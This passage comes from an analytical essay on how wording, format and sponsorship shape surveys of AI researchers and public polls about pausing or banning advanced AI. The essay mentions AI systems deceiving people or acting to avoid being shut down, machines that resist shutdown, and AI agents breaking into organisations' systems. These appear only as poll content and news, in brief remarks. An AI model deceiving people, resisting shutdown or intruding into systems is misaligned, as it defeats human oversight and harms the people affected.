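Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more explanations in the preprint of the same paper, based on their experience testing the questions. People may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not tasks, or they may estimate when employers will actually replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last to become automatable only weakly support the first explanation. The largest category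 was computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners and technicians (56).

The two groups were much closer on when the milestones might first become possible than on when they would become likely. The average probability reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, a gap of only ten years.

Two more split ballots would help separate the explanations. In one, half of the FAOL group could skip the questions about particular jobs, and in the other, half could read the assumption that science continues undisturbed. If neither change moved the date much, the words themselves would be the most likely explanation.

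*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, presents the 69-year gap as a framing effect but misstates the definition of HLMI, describing it as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much lower bar than the one AI Impacts used, which was doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If the survey had used the lower bar, a later date for FAOL would be logical, and framing would not be needed to explain the gap.

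### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varied how respondents gave their forecasts, this time without changing the substance of the question. Half saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. The other half saw three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and filled in the probability of reaching the milestone within each. Each respondent kept the same form throughout the survey, to avoid confusion.

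Respondents who filled in years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who filled in probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Counted from 2023, that means about 2040 and 2057. The much-quoted 2047 is a blend of the two, and using only one half of the sample would have made it seven years earlier or ten years later.

Neither a preamble nor a different definition can explain this gap. Grace and colleagues found that asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, but they do not say why. Respondents may take the printed numbers as hints. Listing 50 years may make that seem a reasonable time to wait, while listing 90% requires people to name a year by which they would be nearly certain, which may lead them to give earlier dates for the other probabilities.

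In the preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know which form was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. That is a sensible way to avoid favoring either form, though the average of two biased figures can still be biased.

Changing the form of the question moved the forecast by 17 years. That is more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast for HLMI moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Comparing two surveys that used different forms could therefore show a large trend where none exists, or hide a real one. AI Impacts avoided this by using both forms in each survey. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years, which is good evidence that opinion had shifted.

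### Three questions about extinction

Wording affected answers to the extinction questions much less. Each respondent saw only one of three questions, all of which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

| Cause and time limit | Respondents | Median | Share who answered 10% or more |
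|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the shares in the last column as "at least" 10% in one place and "greater than" 10% in another. The correct wording must be "at least", because if 51% of a group had answered above 10%, its median would also be above 10%.

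The time limit lowered the answers by 6 points. A decrease was expected, since the risk within a century cannot exceed the risk over all time. With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 5 points, so the effect is probably real, but it reflects a difference in what the questions mean. The effect may be small because people who expect HLMI within a few decades also expect most of the danger to fall within the century.

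The share of researchers who answered 10% or more was 4 points higher when the question named loss of control. Naming it should also have lowered the answers, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The difference is small enough to be chance. If it isn't, naming a specific cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

The medians exaggerate how much mentioning control raised the perceived risk. The median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, but a shift of 4 people in every 100 was enough to cause this. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of them answer 10% or more.

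The same thing seems to have happened between the surveys. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question, which specified no cause or time limit, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. The mean rose far less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three wordings, the share of answers at 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, but the doubling of the median exaggerates the change.

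It is harder to judge whether the gaps among the three wordings persisted in 2024 because, apart from the general question, Portfolio gives only pooled results. The pooled mean was 18.2%, compared with 18.3% for the general question, so the other two wordings must have averaged about 18% between them, although one could have been higher and the other lower. Portfolio also does not compare fixed years with fixed probabilities, so the gap between HLMI and FAOL is the only one described so far that has clearly lasted.

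A fourth question shows that the format can matter more than these wording changes. In 2023, every respondent had to assume that HLMI would exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question, and 38% of respondents gave it 10% or more. Assuming that HLMI exists should, if anything, raise the estimate, but having to leave room for four other outcomes probably lowered it, especially among people who would otherwise have given very high numbers.

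Answers varied far more among respondents than between the three wordings. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares AI models' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who saw the general question, reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

### Percentages or odds

All three extinction questions asked for a percentage. A 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues suggests that this format may greatly affect the answers, at least for lay respondents. According to AI Impacts, one group first saw examples of unlikely events, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given in the usual format. A millionfold reduction would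 turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

The experiment changed the answer format and added examples at the same time. The form "1 in X" makes tiny numbers easy to write, whereas percentages encourage whole numbers between 0 and 100. The lightning example gives people something to compare their answer with. Someone who answers 5% after reading it is saying that extinction is 15,000 times as likely as the lightning strike. Seeing that comparison may make them reconsider, or the example may just pull their answer towards its own low number. To separate the effects of format and examples, researchers would need groups that saw the examples but answered in percentages, and groups that answered in odds without seeing examples.

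Critics could use the result to argue that AI researchers who say 5% really mean something tiny. Grace thinks this unlikely. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, but who feels she should enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave much higher figures, and it would be odd to take an answer of 50% literally but treat 5% as almost nothing. She accepts that many answers of 0% or 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but replacing them with those fractions would not change the median.

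These replies are convincing against the idea that people merely round up, but less so against the possibility that some respondents use 5% as a figure of speech for "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace also argues that if comparisons with rare events brought estimates down to tiny numbers, the people who had thought longest about AI would have met such comparisons and lowered their estimates. Yet respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. However, people who already consider AI dangerous are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so the comparison doesn't show how further thought changes an estimate.

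Grace knew of no replication, and she notes that even a reliable effect would not show which format gives better answers. Until someone repeats the experiment with AI researchers, it seems fair to treat the 5% as evidence that many of them consider extinction a serious possibility, but not as precise enough to distinguish 5% from 2%.

### The greatest worry

In June and July 2024, a University College London survey asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words instead of asking for probabilities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

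This result is compatible with a median extinction risk of 5%. Suppose 100 researchers all put the risk at 5%, but only three worry about it more than anything else. The other 97 worry more about disinformation, unemployment or something else they consider nearly certain. AI Impacts would report a median risk of 5%, and the London team would report that 3% of researchers worry most about extinction.

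AI Impacts' respondents also sounded more or less worried depending on the question. In the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Yet 51% of those who answered a question about extinction put its probability at 10% or more. In 2023, 55% of respondents to another question said people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can hold that view and still give extinction a 5% chance.

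Experts also rank risks differently when asked for their greatest concerns than when asked to rate severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked their three greatest concerns for the next five years from a list of 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may arise because the experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their concerns from the whole list.

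If researchers weighed each danger by its probability and severity, as in the previous section's arithmetic, a 5% chance of extinction would probably top most of their lists. That so few named extinction in London suggests that they don't weigh worries this way, or that they don't hold the 5% very firmly. They may come up with the number when surveyed and seldom think about it otherwise.

The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team gave each of the 3,718 answers up to three codes from a list of 51. "Existential risk" got 3.4%, and separate codes covered "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). An answer about ever more capable AI eventually disempowering humans fell under "disempowerment". AI Impacts' extinction question explicitly includes severe disempowerment, so it covers a broader category than the "existential risk"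 code.

The four codes add up to 10.4%, but this is a maximum, because one answer could carry several of them. All the percentages in the team's table add up to about 137%, so many answers must have had more than one code. The combined share could be as low as 4.0% if every answer with one of the three smaller codes also carried the code for alignment and control. Only a recount of the individual answers could give the exact figure. These answers also don't all concern catastrophe. One researcher under "alignment and control" worried about relying on AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests, which could refer to decisions in a hospital or to ones that threaten civilisation.

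O'Donovan and colleagues did combine some other codes, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. A similar total for loss of control and its consequences would have made a fairer comparison than the 3% in their abstract. It would still have been well below 25%, so it would not change their main finding that most AI researchers, when asked for a single worry, do not mention machines taking over.

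### Does asking about extinction promote the idea?

Beyond the choice between open and closed questions, O'Donovan and colleagues in London write that AI Impacts' framing undermines the value of its findings. They say it treats researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ideas of risk. They would rather ask scientists about their own field and its effects on society.

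Thomas Dietterich, who also objected to naming extinction at all, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that some of them required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build HLMI, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. In the London survey, only 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. However, the assumption applies to the question about five long-run outcomes but not to the three extinction questions. Both kinds of question produced medians of 5% or 10%, so the assumption can't explain why the medians aren't close to zero.

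Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. One of the three wordings does name a cause, people's inability to control AI, and it got answers at least as high as the others. But this cause is still very general, and van Erven might reasonably want a description of what the AI can do and when.

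Other critics point to AI Impacts' funding, some of which comes from backers of effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. In the *FAQ*, Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of it is used to pay respondents in order to reduce nonresponse bias. Readers can judge the survey better by its published wording, which anyone can check for slant, than by its funders' motives.

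Grace responds to the main charge by arguing that the survey does not steer people towards extinction from the start. The invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress. Half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing extinction mentioned even as an example. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the later questions. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

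This last result is strong evidence that strongly worried researchers did not skew the median by being more likely to respond. It does not address Dietterich's complaint that the question influences the people who read it. Critics could even argue that when people who hardly remember thinking about a subject give the same figure as everyone else, the figure may come from the question itself.

Grace also argues that not asking researchers would be worse. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the researchers' answers contradict them. Governments have to bet on some view of the future whether or not anyone collects estimates. Dietterich would rather fund careful studies of each risk and benefit, because he doubts that most respondents do such analysis. Grace partly agrees, since she calls the forecasts rough estimates that should lead to more dedicated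 work.

A survey could test whether the extinction question plants the idea. Researchers could ask everyone the London question about their greatest worry, but put it before the extinction question for a random half of respondents and after it for the other half. If the share naming existential risk rose from 3% to, say, 10% when the London question came second, that would support Dietterich's point, and the size of the increase would show how strong the effect is.

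Grace herself identifies a weakness that reordering the questions would not fix. The questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying. She suspects the share is low, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments. Headlines about the 2023 survey still reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Separate questions about extinction and disempowerment would have made that mistake much less likely.

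## How wording changes support for a pause or ban

Polls of the public vary as much as surveys of researchers. Four sets of pollsters published results within about five weeks in September and October 2026, and support for some kind of caution ranged from under half to about 80%. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about the Sanders and Casar bill. Public First polled six countries for the news site Politico. CBS News worked with YouGov, and the Associated Press with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago.

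| Pollster and sponsor | Sample and dates | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress (no outside sponsor named) | More than 1,300 US likely voters; published 9 September | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First, for Politico | More than 2,000 adults in each of six countries; 13–15 September | AI is good enough now, so pause to reduce the risks; or continue, to gain significant benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
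| YouGov, for CBS News | 2,051 US adults; 16–18 September | How development should proceed, with slowing and stopping as different answers | More for slowing, very few for a full stop |
| AP and NORC | US adults; 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP and NORC, same poll | As above | How important is it for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |

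Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the first result, and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian press report, reported the second. Both paraphrase the questions, so the wording in those rows is approximate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes its main result in words and gives the percentages in charts.

The pollsters also asked different people at different times. Data for Progress polled likely voters, who are not the same group as all adults, and five of Public First's six countries are outside the United States. The news was also changing quickly. The day before Data for Progress published its result, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that many colleagues privately feared AI could kill everyone. Because the polls differ in more than wording, the table can suggest which features of a question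 matter, but not by how many points each one changes support.

### The alternative on offer

Support for Public First's pause did not exceed 51% in any country, at least 17 points below support for the bill. One likely reason is that the bill had a stated purpose. Common Dreams describes the superintelligence it would ban as programs that could surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to stop "machines humans cannot control". If respondents read a similar description, opposing the bill meant allowing machines that nobody could switch off.

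The bill's pause would also end once a federal regulator had set safety rules, while Public First's had no stated end. The bill question was double-barrelled, so the 68% doesn't show how many people would support the permanent ban by itself.

Public First made continuing more attractive by promising "significant benefits" from it. Its pause option also included the claim that AI is already good enough. Someone who finds today's AI disappointing but fears what comes next would have had to accept that claim to vote for a pause.

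The best evidence that support for a ban depends on the alternative comes from a poll that asked the same people about the same ban twice. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that works on AI regulation, polled 1,007 US likely voters; *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. The ban would make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than today's until research had proved that they would be safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred "regulatory guardrails" to the ban by 66% to 21%. The guardrails were mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models.

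At least 42% of the sample (63 less 21) therefore preferred the ban to no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails. Their answers are consistent, because a voter who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least would answer this way. But a campaigner for the ban and an opponent could truthfully report different levels of support for it, 63% and 21%.

In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute reports a smaller shift on data centres. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when it was one with safeguards.

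In the Data for Progress poll, people who opposed the bill were in effect choosing to leave things as they were. That resembles the choice between a ban and no regulation, and the results are also close (68% and 63%). Support for the bill might have been far lower if respondents could have chosen mandatory safety standards instead.

### Slowing down

CBS News and YouGov treated slowing development and stopping it as separate answers, and very few people wanted to stop. Public First asked people to choose between a pause and continuing, so those who wanted slower development had no answer that matched their view. Presumably, some chose the pause as the closest option and others chose to continue because a pause went too far. Some may have chosen neither. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that among Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44%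 wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue, which leaves 16% who picked neither.

Press reports can make such a result look firmer than it is. Digi24 wrote that a majority of adults wanted to suspend development, but even the highest figure, 51% in the United Kingdom, differs from 50% by less than the margin of error.

Other polls offered only two answers, neither of which was to stop development, and found much larger majorities for caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) describes an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% wanted rapid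 progress despite potential errors.

The careful answer won large majorities in both polls because it fits nearly every position except haste. A supporter of a permanent ban could choose it, and so could an engineer who wants to release a new model every few months after thorough testing.

### Judging the speed

In AP-NORC's poll, 64% said AI is developing too fast, which is a judgement about the present rather than support for a policy. Someone who gives that answer may want a ban or new safety laws, or may only fear for their job. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), named job losses as his main concern and imagined self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate.

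The view that AI is developing too fast can easily be misreported as support for slowing it. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, wrote that 70% of people under 30 "think the technology should be slowed". The AP's account mentions only their concern about its speed. Many of them probably do want it slowed, but the question was not about that.

Other pollsters have found almost the same figure this year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 65% around the start of June. Opinion looks stable, which would be surprising after a summer in which AI agents broke into the systems of several organisations.

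The match may be a coincidence, though. In Pew's survey 16% said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, leaving almost nobody undecided. Among respondents with a definite view, 75% in Pew's survey and about 65% in AP-NORC's said "too quickly". Concern about speed has fallen since February if Pew's unsure respondents would have divided like the rest, but it has hardly changed if most of them would have said "about right". YouGov found 71% on a similar question three weeks before it found 65%, so differences of a few points mean little.

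Asking whether AI development is too fast does not reliably give higher or lower figures than asking about a policy. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of the survey's respondents in 2023 thought development was too fast, while 72% in an AI Policy Institute poll preferred to slow it down. In 2026 the order was reversed, with 64% calling development too fast and about half choosing Public First's pause option. Slowing down is a milder policy than pausing, which may explain much of the reversal.

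Even the direction of age differences varies between polls. In the AP-NORC poll, young adults were more likely than older ones to say "too fast" (70% of those under 30, 60% of those 60 and over). But in the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers and 74% of Generation Z preferred slower progress, and in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, older voters were much more likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Before claiming that the young or the old are especially cautious, pollsters should check that a different question gives the same result.

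### Control without a price

About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly the same share said this about protecting workers, and most said it about economic growth and limiting environmental harm. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them very important without deciding what to do when two conflict.

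The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes a poll that asked voters to choose which worried them more, economic disruption or AI falling out of human control. They leaned towards the economy. That is compatible with 8 in 10 wanting control. Similarly, many researchers give extinction a 5% chance, but few name it as their greatest worry.

Support for control was also very high among the AI Policy Institute's respondents when they did not have to give anything up for it. In agree/disagree questions, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. The second statement, read literally, is a conditional halt. Yet only 21% chose the temporary ban over guardrails, so at least 61% agreed with the statement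 without choosing the ban.

Part of the gap may come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements in a survey. The statement also didn't mention a law or its effects, while the ban made the work illegal and covered any system more powerful than today's, whether or not it was smarter than people. The guardrails option was supposed to prevent AI from "evading human control", so many respondents may have thought that guardrails would do what the statement asked for.

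Support usually falls when a question mentions a downside. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* reports that 79% of voters want AI companies to prove their systems safe before release, while 57% want more government oversight even if it means slower progress. Demand Progress is an advocacy group that favours more oversight, so it had no obvious reason to want the lower figure. The two questions are about different policies, so mentioning slower progress may explain only part of the 22-point gap.

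Public First asked about another drawback, falling behind other countries. In Canada and the United Kingdom, 53% accepted this for the sake of safety. Nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not let others overtake it, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

Mentioning a downside of a pause or ban doesn't necessarily make a question fairer. People who already think AI is developing too fast won't see "slower AI progress" as a downside. The pollster also chooses which downside to mention, and mentioning delays to medical treatments would probably lower support more than mentioning delays to better chatbots.

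### How a headline of 64% came about

The 64% from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll is the sum of two answers. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, interviewed the 2,000 US adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October. It told them that "expert-level AI" would perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and that "superhuman AI" would greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks.

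The figures below come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Those marked with an asterisk were calculated by subtraction, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

| How developers should proceed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
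|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34%* |
| *Total "not bought in"* | *57%* | *64%* |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 12%* | 11%* |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| *Total "bought in"* | *17%* | *16%* |

No answer about superhuman AI won a majority. The most popular, at 34%, was the conditional answer, which can attract both people who expect the required proof soon and people who expect it never to come. If the pollsters had left it out, some of the 34% would have chosen "never" and others normal business processes, but the table doesn't show how many would have chosen each.

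Adding the two cautious answers supports the claim that 64% don't want anyone to build superhuman AI before it is shown to be safe, because everyone in both groups holds that view. Only 30% chose a permanent ban, so it would be wrong to say that 64% want one.

The institute combined answers to get the 64% for caution but did not combine those on the other side. Its highlights contrast the 64% with "only 5%" who support "fast, unregulated development", which it calls the status quo. That 5% chose "as quickly as possible". Another 11% chose normal business processes, which arguably better describes how companies were developing AI at the time. With both groups counted, caution leads by 64% to 16%, or four to one, while the published contrast is nearly thirteen to one. Bryson Gillette's own report is also inconsistent, putting support for developing expert-level AI at just under 1 in 10 in its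 summary and at 17% on a later page.

The same poll contains a second, unrelated 64% figure, the share who supported an "immediate pause" until safety is proven. Respondents rated each approach separately, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% therefore supported both, although developers can't pause and go slowly at the same time. Neither of the institute's 64% figures measures the same thing as AP-NORC's, so a news report that cited all three as agreeing would be mistaken.

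### What sponsors change

Some features of the Future of Life Institute's poll suit the institute's campaign. Respondents read that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but not that other researchers expect a slower transition. But they also read that proponents expect "enormous benefits", and the pollsters asked them to rate a list of those benefits, which a sponsor interested only in alarming people would be unlikely to do. Two-thirds considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason to build superhuman AI.

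The institute's claim about knowledge is weaker. Bryson Gillette quizzed respondents on what AI can already do and reported that 72% of high scorers were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the quiz gave a point for saying that AI can deceive people and another for saying that it can act to avoid being shut down, and people who already fear AI are more likely to say so. The score may therefore measure worry as well as knowledge. Other signs of familiarity were associated with more support for AI, with 46% of people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 52% of those who worked in AI or machine learning supporting unrestricted development.

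The AI Policy Institute also has an interest in the result, since it promotes mandatory standards and its report stresses that voters prefer them to every alternative. Its question made the guardrails sound effective by saying that models would have to include protections against bioweapons and loss of control. Respondents who doubted that anyone knows how to build such protections had no way to say so. If the question had said that the guardrails might fail, the ban would probably have won more than 21%. The institute did publish the exact wording of its questions, which allows outsiders to make this criticism.

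No AI company appears as a sponsor of these polls, so they give no direct evidence of how the industry would word the question. Sceptics of regulation have mostly disputed what the results mean. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, called Public First's findings a classic case of technology panic. He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. This is a reason to expect opinions to change as people gain experience, but it doesn't show that the pollsters misreported current opinions. News organisations have less stake in the policy, but they benefit from results that make a clear headline.

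### Lessons for a survey of experts

Experts might resist some of these effects, but this would need to be tested. Like the Data for Progress question about the bill, AAAI's question about a halt offered no rival policy. A better design would randomly assign half the researchers to choose between a conditional halt and no new rules, and the other half to choose between the same halt and legal safety requirements. With 200 researchers in each half, the difference in support for the halt would have a 95% margin of error of at most about 10 points. If changing the alternative shifted researchers' support even a third as much as it did among the voters polled by the AI Policy Institute, the survey would probably detect it.

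Before seeing any data, the organisers should decide which answers they will combine, and treat both ends of the scale alike. They should also publish the count for each answer, including "no opinion", so that readers can separate the combined answers. To find out whether researchers would accept a drawback of a pause or ban, they can mention one, such as a ten-year delay in medical advances, to a random half of respondents.

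Surveys of experts often compare answers by level of expertise. Publications or years of work in the field are safer measures of expertise than a knowledge quiz about what AI can do, because experts disagree about some of the quiz answers for the same reasons they disagree about a pause.

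## Choosing whom to ask

The question of whether to build advanced AI combines several matters, so an organiser has to decide who is an expert on each before inviting anyone. A researcher with a long list of publications knows how AI systems work, but may not be able to estimate the chance of something that has never happened or know how inspectors would find a hidden data centre.

### An expert for each part

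| Part of the question | Who knows most about it | Possible test of membership |
|---|---|---|
| How advanced AI would work and fail | Machine-learning researchers and engineers | A recent paper at a leading venue, or a job training or testing large AI systems |
| How likely people are to lose control of it | Forecasters, with help from the researchers | A public record of accurate forecasts |
| Whether anyone could enforce a halt | Specialists in arms control, export controls and regulation | Several years' work on making or enforcing such rules |
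| Whether it would be bad if machines succeeded us | Nobody in particular | None |

The tests are only suggestions, but each lets an organiser tell whether a person belongs to the group. Some people will pass more than one. The simplest design is to send everyone the same questionnaire and report each group's answers separately.

Most surveys of experts include only machine-learning researchers. Grace and colleagues, who ran such a survey for AI Impacts, warn that their respondents are experts in AI research but not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops. They add that experts often forecast their own subject poorly. The average of many poor forecasts can still be fairly accurate if the errors cancel out, but an error that most of the field shares won't cancel.

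Forecasters usually build their track records on questions that settle within months or a few years, such as elections, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. They also depend on researchers to tell them what AI systems can do.

Policy specialists are most useful for questions about enforcement. National security practitioners gave the Institute for Security and Technology a forecast about human control, but that forecast is largely about technology, where they have no obvious advantage over engineers. Their experience would be more useful for judging whether a rival government would admit inspectors.

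O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as people with special insight into the future. They cite sociological research suggesting that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed, and they advise scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake. But among their own respondents, similar numbers in universities, companies and the public sector agreed that computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks of AI.

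### One forecast from four groups

In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues held a forecasting tournament that shows how much the choice of group can matter. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Some participants were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Grace and colleagues report the medians, with 95% intervals:

| Group | Median | Interval |
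|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts (15 people) | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI, nuclear and biological risk experts numbered 59 in all.

Compared with the superforecasters' median, the AI experts' is about eight times as high and the general existential-risk experts' is more than twelve times as high. These differences could decide a vote on whether to build. The expert described earlier, who would accept a risk of up to 1%, would vote to build if she believed the typical superforecaster and against building if she believed the typical member of any other group.

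Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the nuclear and biological risk experts' forecasts were much closer to the AI experts' than to the superforecasters'. Studying catastrophes may have made these experts more pessimistic, or pessimists may be more likely to study catastrophes. This doubt is stronger for the general existential-risk experts, since few people would choose that career if they thought the risk was negligible. But superforecasters may be too used to questions where the right answer is that nothing dramatic happens. Nobody can check the forecasts before 2100, so the medians can't show which group to trust.

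The groups were also small. The AI experts' interval is wide enough to overlap both the superforecasters' and the general experts', so the order of the three expert groups could easily change in another tournament. The clearest result is that superforecasters gave lower numbers than the general experts and the nuclear and biological risk experts.

Even similar groups can give different medians. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two of the conferences AI Impacts uses. Their respondents gave a median probability of 2% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from HLMI, while the median was 5% in each of AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. A fairly small difference in opinion could have produced this gap, because medians tend to jump between round numbers.

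### Who can judge what would be bad

Machine-learning researchers may know better than other people how AI could escape control, but they are not necessarily better judges of how bad that would be. People can show that they are good at forecasting, because forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, but no event could show that someone was right to consider machine successors a tragedy. The consequences would also fall on everyone, so it is hard to see why an expert's answer to that question should count for more than anyone else's.

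People who work on AI also differ from everyone else in ways that have little to do with knowledge. According to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 73% of experts and 23% of US adults expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. Part of that gap may reflect what the experts know. But they also chose this field, many presumably because they liked its prospects, and many earn their living from it. Asking only them a value question gives extra weight to whatever values lead people to work on AI.

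A defender of expert votes could reply that people can't judge the value of what they don't understand. Someone who pictures loss of control as robots with guns is judging a different future from an engineer who pictures governments gradually handing their decisions to software. People who have thought about the subject for years have also had time to consider objections and drop views they couldn't defend. Moral philosophers have a better claim to this advantage than engineers, though they disagree with one another about what matters.

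The reply is a good reason to inform respondents but a weaker reason to exclude uninformed ones. If specialists differ from the public only because they know more, a clear and balanced briefing should bring the public's answers closer to theirs. An organiser could test this by briefing a random half of a public sample before asking the value questions. Any remaining gap between the briefed half and the specialists would probably come from differences in values, interests, or knowledge too deep to convey in a briefing. Only the difference in knowledge would support giving specialists a larger say.

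Informed people also disagree with each other. About half of the experts told Pew Research Center that AI will one day reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them, compared with 13% of the public. Among the experts, 58% of men but only 30% of women said so, though the comparison isn't perfect because the women may have worked in different branches of AI from the men. The question also combines a forecast about how reliable AI will become with a judgement about what people should decide for themselves.

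For these reasons, a survey should ask both the public and experts its value questions and print the two results side by side, without treating the experts' answers as a correction of the public's.

### How three surveys found their experts

No register of AI experts exists, so researchers have to build their own sampling frames. Three large surveys did this in different ways.

| | AI Impacts | London | Pew |
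|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | June–July 2024 | August–October 2024 |
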